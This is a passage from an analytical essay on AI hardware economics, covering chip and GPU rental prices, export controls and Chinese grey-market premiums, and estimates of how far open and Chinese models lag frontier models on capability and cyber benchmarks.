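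The difference appears to come from Nvidia's margin, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips. Nvidia's gross margin is 73.4%, so production cost is 26.6% of the price. If Nvidia sold the GB300 at cost, its score would rise from 2.33 to about 8.8 (2.33/0.266), and its 8-bit score would rise from about 1.5 to 5.6, close to the TPU's 5.88. The calculation is rough because it applies a company-wide margin to one product, but it suggests that Google's chips are no cheaper to make for the performance they deliver.

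A small developer can't avoid the margin in the same way, because designing a chip has a large fixed cost. If a design cost $1 billion, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of a million, but $100,000 in a run of 10,000.

Another developer could still benefit if Google sold its chips cheaply. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud has more than 100 significant TPU customers. These customers used to rent TPUs in Google's data centres, but Google now also sells complete TPU systems for customers' own buildings and offers them through other providers, including Oracle. Epoch AI's data end before these sales began.

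Google can charge outside buyers well above its own cost and still compete with Nvidia. A TPU v6e would score higher for those buyers than a GB300 until its price reached 2.5 times Google's procurement cost, a margin of 60%. At a margin of 50%, its score would be 2.9, compared with 5.88 at Google's cost. Google doesn't report its margin on TPUs. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from 24% to 36% of revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with Google keeping much of the saving, although most of that revenue came from other services.

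### Prices in China

Nvidia made the H20 to comply with US limits on the speed of chips sold to China. Its score of 0.32 means that Chinese buyers got about a third of the arithmetic speed per dollar that buyers elsewhere got from an H100. In early 2025, the GB200 scored 1.73, more than five times the H20's score, a gap equal to four to six years of progress. The score understates the H20's value for running models, because the chip has fast memory and Epoch AI's measure counts only arithmetic.

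Even this option has largely disappeared. Spending on the H20 peaked at $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and fell to $0.2 billion in the third, and Epoch AI lists no sales in the fourth.

Chinese developers can also buy smuggled chips. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) relays figures that three resellers gave the South China Morning Post. A server with eight B300 chips cost about 22 million yuan ($3 million) in late November 2026, while similar servers in the US cost $770,000 to $1.2 million. Reuters had put the Chinese price at about 4 million yuan a year earlier. Dividing the GB300's score of 2.33 by the Chinese premium of 2.5 to 4 times the US price gives about 0.6 to 0.9. A Chinese grey-market buyer in 2026 therefore got roughly what an H100 buyer got in 2023, when the H100 scored 0.8.

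Much less is known about the price of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI includes two of them in its data but groups them with AMD's chips, older TPUs and several others, so the group's score of 2.42 in late 2025 doesn't show what a dollar spent on Huawei chips buys. Freedom Bunker reports that China's largest technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and two other domestic makers, Enflame and T-Head, because they can't spend the money on Nvidia chips. But other Chinese developers are paying up to four times the US price for Nvidia hardware. This suggests domestic chips are scarce or a poor substitute, partly because many developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

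Many Chinese firms had avoided the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026, the US government announced new limits on this practice and required permission for shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in the Business Times, describes how Asian data centres then looked for American customers for their spare capacity. An index from the startup Liquid Compute shows that the B300's hourly rent fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. In China, one reseller said that B300 rents had risen by nearly 10% since the middle of the month. The restrictions made compute more expensive for Chinese developers and, at least for a while, cheaper for others.

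### How rents fell and then rose

Rents respond to shortages much faster than purchase prices do. Eugene Cheah, founder of the model-hosting company Featherless, found that the H100's hourly rent had fallen from $8 to $2 in about a year (analysis linked in Willison 2024, *11th October 2024*). The price that Epoch AI uses for a new H100 fell by only 7% between 2023 and 2024. Cheah attributed the fall in rents to three causes unrelated to better chips: customers reselling capacity they had reserved, developers adapting open models instead of training new ones, and fewer new companies building large models.

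*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that rents for the H100 and H200 rose, although most of the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips spread. By spring 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. The table combines Cheah's figures with SemiAnalysis's contract survey, as summarised by 2ooks (2026), and Silicon Data's rates, as reported in the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The last three rates come from two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (both 2026).

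| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $8 | Market rate during the shortage |
| October 2024 | $2 | Market rate |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| August 2026 | Near $3 | Silicon Data |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised rates |
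| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied price |

The recovery was uneven. In the first quarter of 2026, short-term rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level while one-year contracts became more expensive. Tunguz reported that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) covers a talk by Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia, who attributed the shortage of AI compute to demand and supply. AI agents call a model many times for a single task, which increases demand. Shortages of electricity, grid connections, memory and chipmaking capacity limit how fast providers can respond. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose sixfold in a year. Nvidia increased its purchase commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through long-term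 memory contracts.

Tunguz also connects jumps in the B200's rental price with the release of major models. This is weak evidence, because developers release major models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a release.

### Why reported rents disagree

In mid-October 2026, advertised H100 rates were 29% higher than the rates in completed rentals. EconoTimes cautions that the two measures use different data and time windows, so the difference isn't a precise estimate of customers' discounts. But advertised rates should usually be higher, because they are what providers ask of customers who make no commitment, and large customers negotiate. The advertised figure was a median of 36 listings from 34 providers, so a small provider's listing counted as much as a large one's. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large rentals, where discounts are most likely.

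Other indices mix the two kinds of price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of cloud providers' rates, marketplace prices and contract surveys, while Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* states that its index uses only real trades. Prices can differ widely between indices. The B200 rented for just under $5 in January 2026 according to Silicon Data, while Ornn's index stood at $2.31 in early March. In late November, the B300's implied price was $10.85, about 50% more than Liquid Compute's $7.19 a few days earlier.

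Reports based on the same data can also give different figures. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to show how rents had changed since January 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that rents rose by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. A Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143% for the H200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the old A100.

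The likely explanation is a mix-up between two measures. Asianet Newsable also reports that rents were 9% to 143% above the level they would have reached if each chip had lost value steadily over six years. The Russian article gives the same lowest and highest figures, so it probably reported this difference as the rise since January. But if the H200's rent had risen by 160% since January, it would be more than 160% above a line that started at the January rent and sloped downwards, and the highest figure is only 143%. Either the line starts somewhere else or the figures come from different dates. The H200's rent clearly rose, because separate reports based on Ornn's index put it at about $3.50 to $3.80 in mid-June, according to FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), and at $6.53 in December.

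CF Benchmarks (2026), which publishes price indices, noted in July that there was no widely established reference price for renting H100s. S&P Global Energy has since started daily price assessments with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible services. Until one of these series has a long record, anyone measuring a trend in rental prices should use the same chip, contract length and index throughout.

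### When newer chips stop being a bargain

For people who rent chips, the gain from moving to newer ones had largely disappeared by late 2026. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so it is a better deal only if it costs less than 2.3 times as much to rent.

| How the developer pays | B300 price relative to H100 | B300 compute per dollar relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|
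| Purchase at Epoch AI's 2025 prices (GB300) | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| New server at typical asking prices | 1.7 times | 1.4 |
| Rental at Liquid Compute's B300 rate | 2.4 times | 0.9 |
| Rental at the implied prices of 28 November | 3.7 times | 0.6 |

Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives median asking prices of $40,555 per GPU for a new H100 server and $68,035 for a B300 server. These figures are uncertain, since US listings for a B300 server range from $770,000 to $1.2 million, or $96,000 to $150,000 per GPU. At the US listing prices, a buyer without an existing order would gain nothing from the newer chip unless H100 servers had become more expensive too.

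Customers can switch between chips, so each chip's hourly rent tends to settle near the value of the work it does in that hour. A new generation lowers rents across the market only when providers install enough of it to end the shortage. Much of the work chips do is now running models, for which memory matters as much as arithmetic. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in late November its implied rent was $6.88, compared with $2.95 for the H100. SemiAnalysis claims that Blackwell chips now generate up to 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation did a year ago, including gains from better software.

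A small developer who wants to train a model may therefore do best with older chips that have less memory. A developer who can work at 4-bit precision could still gain from the B300, which is about seven times as fast at that precision as an H100 is at 8-bit.

### Who gets a long contract

A long contract is usually cheaper per hour, but it requires money in advance. IREN, which builds data centres and rents out AI chips, recently signed a five-year contract at $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment and a shorter one at over $40 million, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. The five-year customer has to prepay about 90% of the cost of the GPUs.

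What a developer pays depends on when it signs as well as on size. According to 2ooks, some H100 customers renewed for four years at their original rates despite the rise in the market. But IREN agreed a new H100 contract with a leading AI laboratory at double the original price. IREN's cloud business has a gross margin of 86%, probably before depreciation on the chips, so companies that rent out chips have been keeping a large part of what their customers pay.

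Small customers may not be able to get a short contract. Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* reports that CoreWeave, a large provider, raised prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three. At $2.35 per GPU per hour, a three-year contract for a single server with eight H100s commits the customer to about $494,000.

Two reports from December suggest that the premium small developers pay is shrinking. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* describes a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX cut its rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, closer to what Anthropic and Google pay. Anthropic had also decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them at around $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

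Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract rents for B300 and GB300 GPUs fell by 10% in November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX sells this capacity, said that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large clusters with fast networks. He has an interest in saying so, but the price cuts for small customers fit his description. If he is right, lower prices for small groups would help developers who run or adapt models more than those who want to train a large one. Repeating GPT-4's training in 90 days would take 6,800 H100s, a cluster large enough to be in the range where he says prices are rising.

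Credit also favours large customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, of which $105 billion supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Small developers get some indirect help from $32 billion in agreements in which Nvidia guarantees specialised cloud companies a minimum rental income. Those companies can then afford to take on customers with short contracts, but they don't have to charge them less.

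### Owning chips as they age

Companies that rent out chips disagree about whether to write them off over about three years or six. The rental price of an H100 rose by half in 2026, though anyone using either schedule, or the 28% yearly loss of value that Cottier and colleagues assumed, would have expected it to fall. The V100, released almost ten years ago, still runs some medium-sized language models, and sellers have started charging about $200 extra for the version with more memory.

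This removes one way small developers could benefit from falling hardware costs. When large companies replace their chips quickly, the old ones reach the second-hand market at low prices, but owners keep old chips that still earn good rents. Although the US restrictions of November 2026 brought many used B300s onto the market, Freedom Bunker describes that glut as temporary.

The rise in rents means that a developer with $1 million can rent 333,000 H100-hours at $3 an hour, down from 500,000 at $2. Repeating GPT-4's training run costs $44 million instead of $29 million. Making up the difference takes about a year if compute per dollar grows by 49% a year, or a year and a half if it grows by 30%.

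A developer that bought its chips before rental rates rose still has as many chip-hours as before. It gives up more rental income by using the chips itself, but its training runs don't have to shrink. If it had 1,000 times as much compute as a renter when the rate was $2, it has 1,500 times as much at $3, although neither has changed its spending and the chips are the same.

The fall in rents from $8 to $2 had the opposite effect, giving renters four times as much compute relative to owners in about a year. If the price of compute halves every two years, that fall shortened a renter's wait by four years, and the later rise from $2 to $3 added back about 14 months. If shared algorithmic progress is as fast as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the fall shortened the wait by about a year and the rise added back less than four months. Either change in rents could be mistaken for a change in how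 fast small developers are catching up, so anyone measuring the gap should record what each developer paid when it trained its model.

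## Testing the claim against measured gaps

If nothing but chip prices changed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need six to nine years to afford the leader's current model. The lags that researchers measure are only months long. Most of their studies compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones, which only approximates the claim's comparison between small and large budgets. The companies behind the best open models have far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they aren't small. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the stock-market value of Z.ai, a Beijing developer of open models, at $65 billion.

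### Open models against closed ones

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and later found a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

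The "not significantly better" test is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculates the scores from resampled benchmark results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these trials. If it instead needed the higher best-estimate score, the average lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release.

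The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

Even the stricter figure may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Leading developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the measured gap excludes these models because outsiders can't test them.

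### One model with several lags

The lag depends on the test, even for a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on an index from Artificial Analysis. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, CAISI placed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

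The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did as well as one released five months earlier.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker Anthropic model that was also seven months older. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of these simulations. From both kinds of test, it estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open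 models released between January and September 2025.

The gap narrowed up to GLM-5.2, but the next one may not be as narrow. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No open model it had tested matched them. By October, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

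CAISI's results show that public tests can understate the gap between models. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. Part of the contrast arises because every strong model now scores above 90% on GPQA, which leaves little room for scores to differ. But Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding capability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained it on.

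The contrast was even sharper for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on answers. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber tasks. User preference is close to a bounded measure, where Fogelson and colleagues would expect followers to draw level early, whereas writing a working exploit takes many correct steps in a row.

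The table lists these lags and two others. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and Epoch AI compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones since 2023.

| Study | Follower | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Best open model | ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model | ECI | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
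| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese model | ECI | 7 (from 4 to 14) |

Most of these results for 2026 fall between four and eight months. They all measure past gaps, so it may take longer to match today's best models.

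### What a fixed price buys

Two comparisons come closer to holding a budget constant, but the budget is the user's. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best score at any price. The gap shrank quickly, which they found remarkable because they had expected expensive models to gain more from long reasoning.

The result shows that users on a budget are catching up, but it doesn't show that developers are. A leading developer can sell a small, cheap model alongside its flagship, so the models being compared may come from the same company. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so the measured gap narrows as the best models approach that maximum.

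Gundlach and colleagues also compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, but found the data inconclusive. The gap between models with about 7 billion parameters and the best models seemed constant or growing. Their theory predicts that this gap will peak around 2027, so a wide gap now would be consistent with it. But the largest gap they observed was in 2023 and 2024, which would be earlier than the theory predicts if it reflects a real trend.

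Hardware explains only a small part of what cheap models can do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year because of competition, better algorithms and better chips. If compute per dollar grows by 30% to 49% a year, chips account for 11% to 25% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. Prices can also differ hugely between models at the same time. AISI estimates that a long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

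Epoch AI compared models that run on one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 with the best models of any size. In August 2025, the best models that fit on such a GPU matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on benchmarks. The lag is probably longer in everyday use, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. A year of progress in chips would have bought at most 1.5 times as much speed for the same money. A model must also fit in the GPU's memory, and memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs got only 9% cheaper a year. Frontier capabilities therefore reached gaming GPUs mostly because developers learned to achieve them with smaller models.

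### How much of the lag cheaper chips can explain

If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, a follower can buy 1.14 times as much compute for the same money after four months. With cheaper chips alone, it could match the leader's model from four months ago only if its budget were at least 88% of the leader's. At 30% a year, its budget would have to be at least 92%.

Followers have much less than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The next table shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to reach the leader's present level, under different assumptions. The ranges come from the two rates for chips. Ho and colleagues give the sixfold rate for algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues give the rates of 2.8-fold for algorithms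 and 3.57-fold for spending.

| What improves | Time to make up a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| Chips only | 5.8 to 8.8 years |
| Chips, and algorithms 2.8-fold a year | 1.6 to 1.8 years |
| Chips, and algorithms sixfold a year | 1.1 years |
| Chips, algorithms 2.8-fold, and the follower's spending 3.57-fold | 10 to 11 months |
| The same algorithms and spending, with chip prices constant | 12 months |

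Comparing the last two rows gives the most realistic estimate of what hardware contributes. If the follower raises its budget as fast as the leader, falling chip prices shorten its lag by one to two months out of twelve, because they speed up everyone's progress and the follower closes the same capability gap in less time.

Ten months is still longer than most of the measured lags. The follower in the fourth row gains a factor of 2.5 in effective compute in four months and a factor of 6 in eight months. To be only four months behind, it needs another factor of about 4 from something that helps followers more than leaders, or a factor of 1.7 to be eight months behind.

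Individual models lead to a similar conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with an ECI of 148.2, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, or 11 times as much. Chip prices cannot explain this difference, because it is measured in operations, not dollars. Compute per dollar rose by 13% to 21% between the two releases, so at market prices Moonshot would have paid 12% to 17% less per operation than OpenAI. Cheaper hardware would account for 5% to 7% of the saving in dollars on a logarithmic scale. Chinese developers often pay more than the market price, so the true share may be lower. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it were three times too high, the hardware share would stay below 15%.

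### Spending, copying and distillation

Followers' budgets are growing. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4-Pro in April 2026. Cheaper chips would account for a 1.4- to 1.7-fold increase, so DeepSeek would have had to spend about twice as much to reach the full threefold rise. Falling hardware prices thus explain a third to a half of the growth in DeepSeek's training compute, but a far smaller share of the lag. Z.ai's budget isn't fixed either, since its revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and it went public in January 2026.

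In its essay, Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed roughly constant because the ratio between their compute budgets has too. Good data exist only for training runs, where the ratio has grown somewhat. Epoch AI then asks whether followers can make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage by using compute better. A method can reduce that disadvantage only if it helps followers more than it helps leaders.

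Inventing better algorithms probably doesn't pass that test, because trying out new ideas takes compute. Leading developers also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and large companies produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Copying other developers' methods is more promising. A small academic team came close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before its full details were public. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But leaders also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their models, and a follower can't benefit from a copied method until it finishes a new training run. Epoch AI doubts that copying could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

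Distillation favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, which scored 97% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 72% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on MATH and 62% on GPQA Diamond, while one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Distillation preserves narrow skills better than broad knowledge, so the apparent saving depends on the test.

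Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to train the models distilled from R1, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, if Anthropic's accusations are right. From a handful of such cases, the essay tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. This roughly matches the missing factor of 1.7 to 4 calculated above, which is encouraging, but both estimates are rough enough that they could agree by chance.

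The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's uneven results support similar accusations against Moonshot. Leading developers block many cyber requests, so a model trained on their models' outputs would see few exploits, which would explain weak cyber results alongside strong general ones. But a developer that cared less about cyber tasks would produce the same pattern.

Followers that rely on distillation also depend on leaders, because they can copy a model only after they gain access to it, and leaders can restrict that access. Epoch AI says followers still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build reasoning models that work across many settings.

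Released weights close more of the gap than any of these methods. A developer with no training budget can download GLM-5.2 and be as close to the frontier as Z.ai was. The developer's position depends on what Z.ai spent and on its decision to publish, while chip prices matter only for running or adapting the model. If companies such as Z.ai stopped publishing weights, the developer's lag would jump even as hardware kept getting cheaper.

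### The "secret sauce" regression

Mertens and colleagues try to separate several of these causes statistically. Most of their 809 models come from a public leaderboard of open models run by Hugging Face, and they added closed models from other sources. They collected the amount of training text by hand and calculated compute from it. Their equation explains a model's MMLU-Pro score *y*, corrected for guessing:

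ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, across three periods from late 2022 to early 2025. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", captures whatever lets one company get consistently more from its compute than others. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to that power converts it to an equivalent multiple of compute. For example, the last period's effect of 0.692 and a β of 0.789 give the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

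Across samples, shared progress explains 3% to 10% of the differences in scores and developer effects explain 14% to 34%. A third to a half remains unexplained. The breakdown differs when Mertens and colleagues follow the best model over time, or the smallest model that can score 15%. The table shows what contributed to each change over time, in log-odds.

| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
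|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30% to 85%, and extra compute accounts for more than all of that increase. Compute's share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. Among small models, compute fell 50-fold while the score barely changed, with shared progress and developers' own techniques contributing about equally to making up the difference. Developers without much compute can therefore reach earlier performance levels with less and less compute, but they have little chance of leading.

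The frontier result depends on uncertain numbers. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, and the comparison starts from Llama 2, the top model in the data for that period, although GPT-4 was already on sale. Compute grew 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but the increase would be about 190-fold if measured from Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute remained the main driver.

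The developer effects are uncertain too. OpenAI's is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so it could easily be zero. The 809 models also overlap in their training, because 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from just 211 base models. The study counts the base model's training text as part of each derived model's compute, although a developer who downloaded the base model did not pay to train it.

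The equation's main limitation for testing the hardware claim is that it measures compute in operations, so it can't distinguish a developer that doubles its compute because chips got cheaper from one that doubles its budget. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, chips improved by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.9, so nearly all of the growth in compute must have come from bigger budgets. The equation also can't isolate the effect of distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count stronger "teacher" models as part of the secret sauce. They left out reasoning models, for which they had no data on inference compute.

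With the estimated slope of 0.789, a year of falling chip prices should raise the score of a fixed-budget developer's model from 50% to between 52% and 53%. Among large models from major developers, the slope is lower, at 0.467, and the gain would be one to two points. The lower slope also helps explain why followers stay close, since a follower with a tenth of the compute of a model that scores 80% would score about 71%.

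### Evidence that would isolate hardware

None of the gap studies described here separates the price of chips from everything else. Three kinds of evidence could do it.

The cleanest evidence would come from developers whose budgets stay constant in dollars, but few publish what they spend. A researcher could instead run the experiment by freezing the code and training data, spending the same sum each year on the best-value hardware, and recording the resulting models' scores. Any improvement would come from hardware, provided the frozen code used each new chip equally well. Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 come close, but he also kept improving the training recipe.

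The rise in H100 rents in 2026 offers a natural experiment because it reduced renters' compute by a third without affecting owners'. If hardware prices matter as the slope predicts, a renter's model that would otherwise have scored 50% should have scored about 3.5 points lower. But this effect would be hard to detect because efficiency varies so much between models. Within the same developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Detecting a 1.5-fold difference in compute against that much variation would take roughly 200 models in each group.

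Changes in the gap over time don't clearly show whether chip prices drive it. If they did, the gap should have grown when one-year H100 contracts became 38% more expensive between October 2025 and March 2026. Epoch AI's measure rose from three months to four, but AISI's fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Developers also train on chips they bought or reserved long before a model comes out, so any effect would appear late.

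Export controls are a larger shock. Chinese developers limited to Nvidia's H20 face a threefold price disadvantage, which is equivalent to roughly five months of progress when effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. That is large compared with the average Chinese lag of seven months. But Chinese developers also had smaller budgets, and they used smuggled chips, rented chips abroad and, allegedly, distilled American models. A proper test would compare them with trailing developers elsewhere with similar budgets, before and after the controls took effect. Epoch AI's essay predicts that the controls will keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but it doesn't make that comparison.
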